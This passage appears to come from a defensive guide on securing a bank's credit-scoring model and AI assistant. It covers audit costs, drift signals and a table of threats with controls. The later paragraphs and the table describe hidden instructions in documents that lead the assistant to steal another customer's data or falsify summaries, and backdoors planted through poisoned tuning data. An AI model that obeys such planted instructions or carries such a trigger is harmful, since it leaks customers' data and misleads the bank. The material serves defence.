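The 40% is perhaps the least certain figure, because verification changes which cheats remain. Adversarial training has to stop at least 28% of them to cover its cost. It will stop few if most have good forgeries, but it may do better if most have temporarily paid down their credit cards. The bank should therefore test adversarial training on the kinds of manipulation that get past verification.

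Small uncertainties in each figure combine into a large one. Suppose the manipulation rate is between 0.25% and 1%, verification stops 60% to 80% of the loss, and adversarial training stops 20% to 50% of the rest at a cost of $0.15 million to $0.40 million. Adding adversarial training could then leave the bank anywhere from $0.34 million a year worse off to $1.05 million a year better off.

A random audit can narrow this range, but only if it is large. If the bank thoroughly checks 2,000 applications and finds 10 manipulated ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.24% to 0.92%, which is too wide a range to decide whether to add adversarial training. Finding 100 in 20,000 would narrow the range to 0.41% to 0.61%. But even at this example's verification cost of $8 per application, the larger audit would cost $160,000, more than the expected gain from a year of adversarial training.

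A bank that already verifies every applicant's income can get much of this information free by recording how often declared and verified incomes differ, although the count misses forgeries that pass verification. Getting it free is a good reason to start with verification when the estimated gains are close.

### Noticing that a choice is out of date

Defaults can take a year to appear, so the bank also needs signals that don't depend on outcomes. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* found that a model's explanations often shift before its AUC falls, and suggests monitoring them for changes. But it compares explanations of the same application before and after manipulation, which the bank can't do because it sees only one version.

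Lenders often track changes in their applicants with the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of past and current applicants in band $k$, such as an income range. Lenders commonly treat an index below 0.1 as stable. If manipulation raises the share of applicants with high incomes from 20% to 20.5%, the index is about 0.0002, so the bank wouldn't notice.

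Counting applications just below the cut-off is more sensitive, because dishonest applicants have little reason to lie more than necessary. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 applications normally score between 0.13 and 0.15. If all 500 manipulated ones also fall in that range, the count rises by about 13%, while chance alone would rarely change it by more than 3%. An advertising campaign could have the same effect, so the bank should audit applications in that range before changing the model.

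The assistant can become less secure when its supplier replaces the model or the bank connects a new tool, and it may not withstand this month's attacks even if it withstood last month's. The bank should therefore repeat its adaptive tests after every such change and on a regular schedule. It should also investigate every blocked request for another customer's account, because the request may mean that someone has already got past the model's own defences.

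The final table lists the controls the bank could try first for each threat. The order depends on the evidence about how well each control works and should change if the bank's own tests give different results.

| Threat | Step attacked | First control | Second control | Remaining weakness | Signal that calls for a new choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model: inflated income | Filling in the application | Income figures directly from an employer or tax office | Adversarial training on small exaggerations | Forged payslips where no direct source exists | Declared and verified incomes differ much more or less often |
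| Scoring model: temporary card repayment | The credit bureau's monthly reading | Adversarial training on feasible changes | A slightly stricter cut-off | Some honest applicants are refused | Scores bunch just below the cut-off |
| Scoring model: false repayment labels | Updating loan records | Comparing labels with payments received | Limits on who can change records | An insider who can alter both records | "Repaid" loans without matching payments |
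| Scoring model: a fraud ring's genuine small loans | Retraining | Investigating groups with implausibly few defaults | Grouping loans by employer, then partition and vote | A trigger that doesn't involve the employer | Large loans default within one small group |
| Scoring model: extraction | Requesting quotes | Less precise quotes | Query limits per verified identity | Insiders and people with many accounts | Long series of varied test applications |
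| Scoring model: membership inference | Requesting quotes | A simple model with less precise outputs | Differential privacy for large, flexible models | Borrowers with unusual records | The bank adopts a more complex model |
| Assistant: hidden instruction to steal data | Reading a document | Fewer tools and per-customer access | Separating reading from acting, as in CaMeL | Instructions that arrive in the account owner's session | A blocked request for another account, or a new tool |
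| Assistant: hidden instruction to falsify a summary | Summarising a document | Confirming important facts with another source | Source labels that the scoring system checks | Facts that have no other source | Summaries differ from confirmed figures |
| Assistant: backdoor from poisoned training | Training or tuning | Reviewing the conversations used for tuning | Restricting the assistant's tools | A trigger that nobody has tested | Strange answers to one phrase, or a new version from the supplier |
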